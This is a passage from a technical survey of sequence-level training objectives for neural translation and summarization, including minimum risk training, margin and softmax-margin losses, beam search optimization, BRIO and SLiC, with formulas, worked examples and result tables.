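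There is a complication. In a log-linear model, raising $\gamma$ has the same effect as multiplying all the feature weights, so the optimizer can cancel it by shrinking the weights. Smith and Eisner therefore controlled the entropy $H$, which is highest when all candidates are equally likely, and minimized

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] - T\,H(p).$$

They started with a high temperature $T$, which favors an even distribution, and halved it at each step. Once $T$ was low, they switched to doubling $\gamma$.

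They tuned eight feature weights on 200 sentences per language pair, using lists of the 200 best translations. The three systems they compared differed only in how they chose the weights. These are the BLEU scores on 2,000 test sentences:

| Method | Finnish-English | French-English | German-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.0 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| MERT | 10.3 | 26.2 | 20.9 |
| Annealed minimum risk | 16.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 |

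The improvements over MERT were statistically significant in all three languages, but only the Finnish one was large. Smith and Eisner thought the Finnish improvement might be partly due to length, since their method gave the word penalty more weight, which produced shorter translations. Their method did not always beat MERT on the tuning data, which suggested to them that its advantage came from better generalization rather than better minimization. They also found that approximating the expected BLEU of the whole corpus worked significantly better than adding up sentence-level scores.

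### Shen's version for neural translation

A neural translation model has far more parameters than eight, and nobody can list its possible outputs. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, started from a recurrent network trained by maximum likelihood and continued as follows:

1. Put the reference translation in the candidate set $S$.
2. Sample 100 translations from the current model, add them to the set and remove duplicates.
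3. Compute the cost of each candidate, by default its smoothed sentence-level BLEU with a minus sign.
4. Raise the candidates' probabilities to a power $\alpha$ and renormalize them over the set.
5. Compute the average cost and take a gradient step to lower it.

Steps 4 and 5 use the formulas

$$Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^\alpha}, \qquad \tilde{R}(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\text{cost}(y).$$

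The exponent $\alpha$ corresponds to Smith and Eisner's $\gamma$, but Shen and colleagues kept it fixed. Values above one sharpen the distribution and values below one flatten it. They chose 0.005, which flattens it almost completely. For example, if two translations have log-probabilities of −10 and −20, the first would have 99.995% of the weight without the exponent, and the second would hardly affect training. With an exponent of 0.005, the first has 51% and the second 49%. On Chinese-English validation data, an exponent of 0.1 lowered BLEU dramatically, and 0.0001 gave worse results than 0.005.

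MRT raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese-English test sets, with the largest gain from 33.7 to 40.9. Two people compared translations of 100 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred the MRT version in about 54% of cases and the maximum-likelihood version in about 23%. BLEU rose much less for the other language pairs, from 29.9 to 31.3 for English-French and from 16.5 to 18.0 for English-German. Shen and colleagues suggested that this was because the Chinese-English data had four reference translations per sentence, while the other data had one, and because Chinese and English are less closely related than the other pairs.

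Training on a metric did not always produce the best result on that metric. Shen and colleagues also trained on translation edit rate (TER), which measures how many edits would turn the output into the reference translation. Training on TER lowered it on the validation set from 60.9 to 53.8, but training on BLEU lowered it slightly further, to 53.5. Training on TER also left BLEU a little below its starting value, while training on BLEU raised it by six points. They thought the cause might be that training uses sentence-level metrics and evaluation uses corpus-level ones. Metrics that are themselves neural networks caused further problems, which recurred with reward models.

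### The gradient and its built-in baseline

The gradient of the risk shows what MRT does to each candidate. Since $\log Q(y) = \alpha \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log Z$, with $Z$ the sum in the denominator, the gradient of $Q$ is

$$\nabla Q(y) = \alpha\,Q(y)\Big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \sum_{y' \in S} Q(y')\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y' \mid x)\Big].$$

Multiplying by the cost, adding up over the candidates and collecting terms gives

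$$\nabla \tilde{R} = \sum_{y \in S} \underbrace{\alpha\,Q(y)\,\big[\text{cost}(y) - \tilde{R}\big]}_{\text{weight}}\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The weight on a candidate's log-probability is therefore $\alpha$ times its renormalized probability times the difference between its cost and the mean cost. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a candidate with a negative weight becomes more likely. With $\alpha = 1$, the three candidates have these weights:

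| Candidate | Probability | Cost | Cost minus mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.34 | −0.102 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.072 |

B is the only candidate better than average, so it is the only one whose log-probability MRT raises. If each log-probability could move freely, a step of size 1 would change the renormalized probabilities to 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19 and lower the risk from 0.54 to 0.52. The weights sum to zero, so the loss would not change if all three log-probabilities fell by the same amount. This property later mattered for preference losses.

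Ranzato and colleagues had used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. It samples an output, multiplies its reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and moves the parameters in that direction. In its simplest form, it uses one sample and no comparison. If the reward is one minus the cost and the sample is C, the reward is 0.1, so REINFORCE makes this bad translation slightly more likely, whereas MRT compares it to A and B and makes it less likely. Over many samples, REINFORCE also moves probability toward the better outputs, because it raises them more and the probabilities must add up to one. But individual updates are noisy. Practitioners reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, such as the average of past rewards, so that a poor output has a negative reward. In MRT, the mean cost already serves as the baseline. MRT therefore needs at least two different candidates, since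 a lone candidate always has the mean cost and a weight of zero.

*Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as widely used for training language models to reason. Like MRT, GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. Unlike Shen's version of MRT, it uses an unweighted mean and divides the differences by the standard deviation of the rewards.

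### Does lowering the sampled risk raise the expected reward?

Shen and colleagues wanted to minimize the risk over all possible translations, which they approximated with the renormalized risk over a sample. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that training on this approximation can end at parameters that do not minimize the true risk, or equivalently do not maximize the expected reward.

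Their counterexample is a model with a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 0.5 and three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1 - \theta - 2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5\theta - \theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$. If each update uses two sampled outputs and $\alpha$ is 1, MRT instead settles at about $\theta = 0.295$. REINFORCE does not have this problem, because its average update follows the true gradient of the expected reward.

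The proof is correct, but the reward lost in this example is tiny. The expected reward at 0.295 is 0.5605, compared with a maximum of 0.5625. Choshen and colleagues point out that encoding the parameter differently could put its two values arbitrarily far apart, though that alone would not change the rewards.

The bias arises because MRT counts probability twice. A likely output appears more often in the sample, and $Q$ also gives it more weight. An exponent near zero removes this extra weighting. The weights in the update become proportional to each cost minus the unweighted average cost, and if duplicates stay in the sample, the average update points exactly along the true gradient. In the counterexample, that update is zero at $\theta = 0.25$, the right answer. Shen's exponent of 0.005 comes close to this case, but removing duplicates and adding the reference translation both introduce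 other biases. So MRT as Shen and colleagues ran it does not exactly optimize the expected reward, but the counterexample exaggerates one source of the error by using an exponent of 1.

### Better translations or sharper distributions?

Choshen and colleagues also questioned whether the reward was responsible for the gains in BLEU. They trained a German-English system with REINFORCE and a reward based on BLEU, which improved its test score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, which carries no information about quality, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

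Their explanation is that a model samples mostly the tokens it already considers likely, and a positive reward makes whatever it samples more likely. In theory, rare samples of other tokens cancel this out when the reward is constant. In practice, translation training samples each context only a few times, so the distribution becomes more peaked. After training with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82. A more peaked distribution can improve BLEU even if the model has learned nothing about which translations are good.

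They also doubted that REINFORCE could correct many mistakes. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens, the correct token had a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most likely at the start had 1, and the rest had 0. The correct token became the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it had started second. In the real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the correct token ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

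These results apply less directly to MRT, because Choshen and colleagues ran the translation experiments with REINFORCE. In their simulation of MRT, with 20 samples and an exponent of 0.005, the correct token could again rise from second place, but rising from third was difficult. The distributions became only slightly more peaked. They attributed this to the comparison between candidates, which keeps tokens outside the sample from losing probability.

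Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, accepted that MRT's estimate is biased but noted that MRT had worked despite this. They repeated the constant-reward test in two settings, both of which involved learning to translate German talks into English. One starting model had already trained on the same talks, while the other had trained on different text and had to adapt. The table shows BLEU on the test set and, for the model that had to adapt, the relative increase in the average probability of its top token.

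| Training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain | Increase in top token's probability, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1 | 20.4 | – |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.1 | 20.4 | 115% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.2 | 22.6 | 89% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU minus average reward | 34.4 | 24.5 | 95% |
| MRT with five samples | 34.7 | 27.1 | 104% |
| Token-level training on the reference translations | – | 29.4 | 25% |

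In the new domain, the constant reward produced the most peaked distributions in the table and no gain in BLEU, while token-level training produced the least peaked distributions and the largest gain. Peakedness therefore cannot explain the improvements there. The MRT results agree less well with the earlier simulation, in which MRT barely made the distributions more peaked. Here it increased peakedness more than REINFORCE with a BLEU reward did.

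The two groups also disagree about baselines. Choshen and colleagues reported that their system stopped learning when they subtracted a constant to center the rewards on zero, and took this as a sign that the reward was not causing the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer gained almost two BLEU points in the new domain by subtracting the average reward. MRT gained another 2.5 points, although it also used five samples per sentence to REINFORCE's one.

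When the model had already trained on the talks, the gains were at most about half a point, as small as those of Choshen and colleagues. Kiegeland and Kreutzer concluded that there was little left to learn from the reward in that setting. This explains why such small improvements are a poor test of what the reward contributes, but not why Choshen and colleagues gained 0.4 points from a constant reward while Kiegeland and Kreutzer gained almost nothing from one. Shen and colleagues had gained far more on data that their model had already seen, so the limit is not general. The experiments in the new domain show that the reward can matter, and that token-level training is the better choice when reference translations are available.

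### Where researchers use it now

Lyu and Ke still use MRT under its own name. Their system, *COMO* (2026), converts images of molecules into strings of characters in a standard chemical notation, where a single wrong character can make the string invalid. During training, the system samples 32 candidates and scores each on its chemical validity, whether it exactly matches the right answer, and how similar the two molecules are. It alternates this with token-level training. COMO achieved the highest accuracy on all ten benchmarks, beating the best earlier systems by up to 15.1 percentage points on images from chemistry journals. The same training raised a different model's accuracy on real-world images by a factor of between 2 and 20.

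*MolSight* (2025) had used GRPO for the same task. According to Lyu and Ke, the GRPO stage lowered exact-match accuracy on patent images from 91.2% to 90.3% in the published checkpoints. This does not show that MRT is better than GRPO, because the systems also had different rewards and training data, and *MolSight* sampled only four candidates per image.

Phan, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Small Language Models for Power Outage Report Generation*, used MRT to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, to convert power-outage reports into a standard XML format. Each output's loss was one minus its BLEU score, as in the translation work. The average of the model's text and XML tag accuracies rose from 16.2% to 69.0%. Most of the improvement was in tag accuracy, which rose from 3.6% to 87.2%. But Phan and colleagues compared the trained model only to the original.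 Token-level training on the same 1,000 pairs of reports might have taught it the format as well.

Speech recognition uses the same objective, called minimum word error rate training, with the number of wrong words in a transcript as the loss. The survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) describes how researchers renormalize the probabilities over a k-best list and subtract the average number of errors. They usually do this after the main training, as Shen and colleagues did.

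*The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (Novosad, 2026) shows how minimum risk training can fail. The starting model got 6.0% of words wrong on development data, and all four attempts at this training added between 6.2 and 8.9 percentage points to that error rate. The model already transcribed its training data almost perfectly, so choosing the best candidate every time would have lowered the error rate there by only 0.007 points. With differences that small, the gradient followed noise. For a second model, the possible improvement was about 100 times as large, but the error rate still rose slightly, so having better candidates to learn from was not enough in that case.

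*Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) deals with the problem by selecting training data. GRPO provides no learning signal from a recording if all its sampled transcripts have the same reward, just as the risk gradient vanishes when all costs are equal. The researchers sampled 10 transcripts for each recording in a random subset of the data and kept the recordings where the best transcript was better than a typical one by the largest margin.

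GRPO has also been applied to translation. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) used it to train a multilingual translation model, with rewards from two neural quality estimators that do not need reference translations. They name Shen's MRT as a forerunner. Quality improved in all 13 languages, but the amount varied widely. On chrF++, a metric that compares runs of characters and words, their larger model gained 5.0 points in Traditional Chinese, where it started weakest, and about 0.1 in Arabic, where it was already strong. Three passes of token-level training on human translations gave better results on average.

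The closest match to the older formulas comes from Qu and colleagues. Their method, listwise policy optimization (LPO), gives each sampled response a score equal to the change in its log-probability since sampling. It then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one over the group. One version of LPO maximizes the average reward under these probabilities minus a penalty, $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the probabilities before the update. Those are all equal at first, and the divergence from an even distribution is a constant minus the entropy. The objective is therefore

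$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + \tau\,H(p) + \text{constant},$$

which is Smith and Eisner's formula with the signs reversed and $\tau$ in place of the temperature. Smith and Eisner lowered the temperature on a schedule, while Qu and colleagues set $\tau$ from the rewards in each group, for example to their standard deviation. Scoring changes rather than plain log-probabilities also avoids counting probability twice. In tests on logic, mathematics, programming and geometry, LPO reached higher accuracy during training than the group-based methods it was compared with.

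## How did margin losses reach neural sequence models?

Taskar, Guestrin and Koller applied a loss closely related to MIRA's hinge loss to labeling problems in *Max-Margin Markov Networks* (2003). They trained models to read handwritten words averaging about eight letters. An eight-letter word has 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible readings. A standard margin classifier would require the correct reading to outscore all the others by the same margin, whether they had one wrong letter or eight. Their method made the required margin proportional to the number of wrong letters.

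### The structured hinge loss

If $t$ is the correct output and $s(y)$ the model's score for an output $y$, the requirement is

$$s(t) - s(y) \ge \text{cost}(y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Often no setting of the weights meets all these conditions, so the method allows each training example some slack and penalizes it. The smallest slack that satisfies every condition is

$$L = \max_y \big[s(y) + \text{cost}(y)\big] - s(t).$$

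This is the structured hinge loss. It cannot be negative, because $y = t$ is one of the options and has a cost of zero. It is also at least the cost of the output the model picks, because a wrong pick scores at least as high as $t$, so the bracket exceeds $s(t)$ by at least that cost. Training therefore lowers an upper bound on the cost. In a linear model the loss is convex, so it has none of the local minima that MERT needed many starting points to deal with.

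In translation, even the best candidate usually has some cost, so the margin is the difference between the two candidates' costs. Suppose one translation has a cost of 0.4 and a score of −1.0, and a worse one has a cost of 0.7 and a score of −0.9. The margin is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The better translation should score at least 0.3 higher than the worse one but scores 0.1 lower, so the loss is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

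Letting the cost set the margin is called margin rescaling. Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, compared it with slack rescaling, which keeps the margin at 1 and multiplies any shortfall by the cost. The two can disagree about which mistake matters. Suppose the correct reading of a word is "house", with a score of 4, while "mouse" scores 3.5 and "candy" scores 0:

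| Reading | Wrong letters | Lead of "house" | Margin rescaling | Slack rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| candy | 5 | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 0, as the lead exceeds 1 |

Under margin rescaling, the loss comes from "candy", which the model is not close to choosing. Tsochantaridis and colleagues described this as one of the method's two disadvantages. The other, already a concern in MIRA, is that the costs and the scores must be on compatible scales. In slack rescaling, adjusting a single constant compensates for any change in the scale of the costs.

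Margin rescaling nevertheless became more common. Bauer, Görnitz and colleagues attribute this to the search each method needs during training. Margin rescaling has to find the output that most violates its margin, which is the one with the highest score plus cost, like Chiang's fear translation. When the cost is the number of wrong letters, a program can add 1 to the score of each wrong letter and run the same search it uses to read a word. This shortcut does not work for slack rescaling because it multiplies the cost by the score difference.

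Tsochantaridis and colleagues built their training algorithm around this search. The algorithm starts with an empty working set of conditions. For each example, it finds the worst violation, and if this exceeds the current slack by more than a small tolerance, it adds the violated condition to the set and solves for the weights again. They proved that the number of conditions it needs does not depend on the number of possible outputs. MERT follows a similar pattern when it merges k-best lists.

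### Softmax-margin

The structured hinge loss uses only one competing output at a time. Gimpel and Smith (2010), in *Softmax-Margin CRFs*, replaced its maximum with a sum over all outputs:

$$L = -s(t) + \log \sum_y \exp\big[s(y) + \text{cost}(y)\big].$$

Without the cost, this is the negative log-likelihood of a log-linear model, and the sum is its normalizer. Putting the cost inside the normalizer treats bad outputs as if the model had scored them higher, so training lowers their scores more. Speech recognition researchers had already used a similar loss.

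The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth stand-in for the maximum. It is always larger, but by no more than the logarithm of the number of outputs. For the two translations above, measuring cost relative to the better one gives

$$1.0 + \log\big(e^{-1.0} + e^{-0.9+0.3}\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{0.4}\big) = 0.91,$$

where the hinge gave 0.4. For any pair with margin $m$ and lead $d$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{m-d})$, the logistic curve shifted by the margin, a shape that reappears in preference losses. Unlike the hinge, it still pushes the scores apart once the better translation leads by the full margin. Multiplying the exponents by a constant and dividing the result by it makes the curve sharper. With a constant of 10, the loss for the original pair is 0.402, almost the same as the hinge.

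Softmax-margin is also related to the expected risk. Gimpel and Smith rewrote it as

$$L = -\log p(t) + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\text{cost}}\big] \;\ge\; -\log p(t) + \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}],$$

where the expectation is over the model's own distribution. The last term is the risk that minimum risk training minimizes. Softmax-margin is thus an upper bound on the hinge, the risk and the negative log-likelihood, and for log-linear models it is convex, while the risk usually is not.

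They tested it on finding the names of people, places and organizations in news articles. These are the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on the test set:

| Training method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Structured hinge | 85.28 |
| Likelihood | 85.46 |
| Expected risk | 85.59 |
| MIRA | 85.72 |
| Softmax-margin | 85.84 |

The improvements over the hinge and likelihood were statistically significant, but those over risk and MIRA were not. Risk training was sensitive to its starting weights, and it learned nothing when they were all zero, so Gimpel and Smith started it from the likelihood model's weights.

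To sum or search over every output, all these methods needed a cost that splits into the same small pieces as the score. F1 does not split this way, so Gimpel and Smith trained on the number of wrong labels instead. Sentence-level BLEU does not split this way either. Auli and Lopez (2011) applied the softmax-margin loss to parsing in *Training a Log-Linear Parser with Loss Functions via Softmax-Margin*, and Auli later worked on the neural comparison by Edunov and colleagues.

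### Beam search optimization

Unlike linear models, neural translation models have non-convex losses and condition each word on all the previous ones. Because of this second difference, no practical algorithm can find the highest-scoring translation, let alone the one that violates its margin most. Wiseman and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning as Beam-Search Optimization*, therefore applied the margin to partial translations during beam search.

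Their method runs beam search on each training sentence and compares the start of the reference translation with the lowest-ranked candidate on the beam. The reference prefix has to lead that candidate by at least 1. Otherwise, the step adds to the loss

$$\text{cost} \times \big(1 - s(\text{reference prefix}) + s(\text{last candidate on the beam})\big),$$

and the search restarts from the reference prefix. For example, if the target is "a red dog runs quickly today" and the first four words fall off the beam, the search continues from "a red dog runs". At the last word the rule is stricter, and the whole reference translation has to beat the best wrong candidate. Since the cost multiplies a shortfall from a fixed margin, this is closer to slack rescaling than to margin rescaling.

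Wiseman and Rush also dropped the step that turns next-word scores into probabilities. Those probabilities add up to one after any prefix, even a wrong one, so the continuations of a mistake share as much probability as the continuations of a correct start. Researchers call this label bias. With raw scores, the model can give a low score to everything that follows a mistake.

The model did not learn from random initial weights, so Wiseman and Rush first trained it on the usual token-level loss, then gradually widened the beam from two candidates to six. On German-English translations of TED talks from the IWSLT 2014 evaluation campaign, BLEU rose from 24.03 to 26.36. Most of this improvement seems to have come from training against the model's own search errors, because replacing a cost based on sentence-level BLEU with a constant cost of 1 only lowered the development score from 28.45 to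 28.21. Training processed about 1,500 tokens per second, compared with 13,000 for token-level training.

### Five losses on one translation model

Edunov and colleagues took a simpler approach and computed the older losses over a small candidate set of complete translations. With $u^*$ for the pseudo-reference, $\hat{u}$ for the candidate with the highest score and every sum running over the candidate set, the five losses that Edunov and colleagues compared are

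$$L_{\text{SeqNLL}} = -\log p(u^*) + \log \sum_u p(u)$$

$$L_{\text{Risk}} = \sum_u \text{cost}(u)\,\frac{p(u)}{\sum_{u'} p(u')}$$

$$L_{\text{MaxMargin}} = \max\big[0,\ \text{cost}(\hat{u}) - \text{cost}(u^*) - s(u^*) + s(\hat{u})\big]$$

$$L_{\text{MultiMargin}} = \sum_u \max\big[0,\ \text{cost}(u) - \text{cost}(u^*) - s(u^*) + s(u)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{SoftmaxMargin}} = -\log p(u^*) + \log \sum_u \exp\big[s(u) + \text{cost}(u)\big].$$

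SeqNLL uses length-normalized probabilities and raises the pseudo-reference's share of their total over the candidate set. The max-margin loss uses scores $s$, which are the network's raw outputs averaged over the tokens.

Adding a third candidate to the earlier pair makes the differences easier to see. A is the best translation, with a cost of 0.4 and a score of −1.0. B has a cost of 0.7 and a score of −0.9, and C has a cost of 1.0 and a score of −1.1. The table uses these scores in all five losses and treats them as log-probabilities where a formula contains $p$. The last three columns show how strongly gradient descent would push each score up or down if that score could move freely.

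| Loss | Value | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqNLL | 1.10 | +0.67 | −0.37 | −0.30 |
| Risk | 0.69 | +0.097 | −0.003 | −0.093 |
| MaxMargin | 0.40 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| MultiMargin | 0.90 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| SoftmaxMargin | 1.82 | +0.76 | −0.36 | −0.40 |

SeqNLL pushes B down harder than C because B is more likely, even though C is the worse translation. SoftmaxMargin includes the cost, so it pushes C down harder. Risk hardly changes B, whose cost is close to the average. MaxMargin does not use C, whereas the original structured hinge loss would have, because C violates its margin by 0.5 and B by only 0.4. Edunov and colleagues used the highest-scoring candidate instead, so MaxMargin is zero whenever that candidate is also the best by BLEU.

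They made two other changes to the classical max-margin loss. They multiplied the margin by a constant chosen on validation data to deal with the incompatible scales. They also replaced the human translation with the pseudo-reference, which worked slightly better in early experiments. Adding the human translation to the candidates could destabilize training by lowering the probabilities of nearly all outputs.

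The main experiment used about 160,000 sentence pairs from the same collection of TED talks that Wiseman and Rush had used. A convolutional network first trained on a token-level loss with label smoothing, which moves a small share of the target probability from the correct token to the rest of the vocabulary. It then trained for another 10 to 20 passes through the data on one of the five losses, mixed with the token-level loss. For each sentence, beam search generated 16 new candidates from the current model. Edunov and colleagues ran every version five times from different random starting points and reported these averages and standard deviations on the test set:

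| Training | BLEU | Standard deviation | Gain over label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 31.78 | 0.07 | −0.45 |
| Token-level with label smoothing | 32.23 | 0.10 | – |
| MaxMargin | 32.55 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| MultiMargin | 32.59 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| SeqNLL | 32.68 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| SoftmaxMargin | 32.71 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Risk | 32.84 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

### What gains of half a BLEU point can support

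Random variation between runs is too small to explain the improvement over the baseline. With standard deviations near 0.1, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.06, and even MaxMargin's gain is more than five times that.

The ranking of the five losses is less secure. Risk's lead of 0.29 over MaxMargin is also about five standard errors, but its lead of 0.13 over SoftmaxMargin is less than three, and five losses give ten pairs to compare. MaxMargin and MultiMargin are effectively tied. The standard deviations measure only variation from the random starting points, not from the choice of test sentences or settings. In the code that Edunov and colleagues released, the mixing weight is 0.5 for Risk and 0.4 for the other losses, so the table compares the losses as tuned, not the formulas alone. They concluded that the sequence-level losses performed similarly.

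The starting model affected the gain in BLEU more than the choice of loss did. Edunov and colleagues rebuilt the smaller recurrent network that Wiseman and Rush had used and trained it with Risk, which raised BLEU by 2.75 points, from 23.93 to 26.68. Risk raised BLEU by only 0.61 points on the stronger convolutional network. Wiseman and Rush's beam search optimization had gained 2.33 points from nearly the same recurrent baseline. The 0.42-point difference is weak evidence that Risk is the better loss, because the two groups used different optimizers and the comparison relies on one reported score for each method.

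However, a stronger baseline sometimes gained more from sequence-level training. In a version of the experiment with five candidates per sentence, Risk added 0.64 BLEU to a model trained with label smoothing but only 0.33 to a weaker model trained without it. Edunov and colleagues thought label smoothing helped because it produces less peaked distributions, which give sequence-level training more room to improve.

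Readers may not notice gains this small. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared metric scores with human judgments for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. When two systems were 0.27 BLEU apart, BLEU and human judgments agreed on which was better only 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Agreement was 55% at a gap of 0.52 and 60% at 0.78. By these figures, a gain the size of Risk's over the baseline would match human judgment less than 60% of the time, and the gaps between the five losses would be almost no help in predicting which translations people prefer.

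Those averages are probably too pessimistic here, because they include unrelated systems, which BLEU compares badly. For a gap of 2 BLEU, Kocmi and colleagues found about 90% agreement when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% when different teams had built them. All the models in the main experiment come from the same baseline. But the sequence-level losses train on BLEU directly, so a higher BLEU score is weaker evidence of better translations than it would be for a system trained without BLEU. Even for much larger gaps, of 3 to 5 BLEU points, *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that about a quarter of system pairs are of similar quality in human evaluations.

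On the much larger WMT'14 English-French dataset, with 35.5 million sentence pairs, Edunov and colleagues tested only Risk. It raised test BLEU from 40.58 to 40.95. With a stronger decoder, the gain was only 0.20, from 41.02 to 41.22. Further training on news commentary produced their best result, 41.47 with Risk, compared with 41.26 without it, but on the validation set the two versions scored 34.50 and 34.51, respectively.

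## Which of these losses did sequence-likelihood calibration take over?

Researchers in text summarization adopted margin losses because a fine-tuned model's probabilities do not show which of its own outputs are good. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this weakness in BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned to summarize news articles. It compared the best and worst of several summaries that BART wrote for each article. The best averaged 54.0 on ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with a human-written summary, and the worst averaged 33.5. BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, slightly above chance.

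The token-level loss is lowest when the human-written summary has all the probability, so it doesn't indicate how to order two other summaries. But beam search compares candidates by their probabilities. BART's ROUGE-1 fell from 44.3 with a beam of 4 to 42.8 with a beam of 100, even though a wider search considers more candidates and should find better ones.

### BRIO and the rank-distance margin

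BRIO trains the model to put its own candidates in the right order. Liu and colleagues generated 16 summaries per article and sorted them by ROUGE, so that $y_1$ is the best. The loss is

$$L = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\ \lambda(j-i) - f(y_i) + f(y_j)\big), \qquad f(y) = \frac{\log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|^{\alpha}},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is a hinge loss on every pair of candidates, with a margin that grows with their distance in the ranking. The best summary has to lead the second by $\lambda$ and the tenth by $9\lambda$, however large or small the differences in ROUGE are. The max-margin and multi-margin losses of Edunov and colleagues fall to zero once the pseudo-reference has a large enough lead, whatever the order of the other candidates. BRIO's loss depends on the whole order, as PRO does.

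On the CNN/DailyMail news collection, $\lambda$ was only 0.001, but the scores were also small. Because $\alpha$ was 2, a 60-token summary with a log-probability of −30 would score −0.008.

A model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries, but it could still choose among summaries written by BART, which raised ROUGE-1 from 44.3 to 47.3. Liu and colleagues therefore added the token-level loss, following Edunov and colleagues, and gave the ranking loss 100 times its weight. The resulting model's summaries scored 47.8 with the usual beam of 4 and 48.2 with a beam of 100, so a wider search now helped. A second round of training, on candidates from the improved model, raised the beam-4 score to 48.0. Liu and colleagues cited Och's paper on MERT for this loop of generating and training.

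Some of the improvement came from the model no longer copying flaws in the data. About 3% of the human-written summaries in the test set contained the words "click here", left over from a web link. BART wrote this phrase in 96 of its 11,490 test summaries, while the BRIO model never did. Liu and colleagues suggest that candidates with the phrase rarely had high ROUGE scores, so training made them less likely.

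### SLiC's four calibration losses

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, turned this idea into a general third stage of training, after pretraining and fine-tuning. Sequence-likelihood calibration (SLiC) works as follows:

1. Generate candidates for every training input with the fine-tuned model, usually 15 by beam search. This happens once, before calibration starts.
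2. Score each candidate $y$ by its similarity $s(y)$ to the human-written target. SLiC compares the model's internal representations of the two texts, over spans of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens.
3. Continue training on a calibration loss plus a regularizer, a term that keeps the model close to the fine-tuned one.

Zhao and colleagues tried four calibration losses. With $y_+$ for the more similar candidate of a pair and $y_-$ for the less similar one, they are

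$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\ \beta - \log p(y_+) + \log p(y_-)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\ \beta\,[s(y_+) - s(y_-)] - \log p(y_+) + \log p(y_-)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{list rank}} = \sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\ \beta\,|i-j| - \log p(y_i) + \log p(y_j)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\sum_i s(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i)}{\sum_j p(y_j)}.$$

All four of SLiC's losses have predecessors. The rank loss is a hinge with a constant margin on randomly drawn pairs, which is close to what PRO computes when its classifier is a support vector machine. The margin loss is the cost-scaled hinge from structured prediction, because if cost is one minus similarity, the difference in similarity is the difference in cost. However, Edunov and colleagues always compared candidates to the pseudo-reference, while SLiC draws both members of the pair at random. The list rank loss is BRIO's loss without length normalization.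 The reward loss equals the expected risk minus one, because the weights add up to one. Edunov and colleagues, though, computed the risk with length-normalized probabilities.

An invented example shows how the losses differ. Candidates A, B and C have similarities of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.20 and log-probabilities of −12, −11 and −13. The last three columns give the loss for each pair.

| Pair | Gap in similarity | Lead in log-probability | Rank, β = 2 | Margin, β = 10 | List rank, β = 2 |
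|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.02 | −1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| B over C | 0.38 | 2 | 0 | 3.8 − 2 = 1.8 | 0 |
| A over C | 0.40 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

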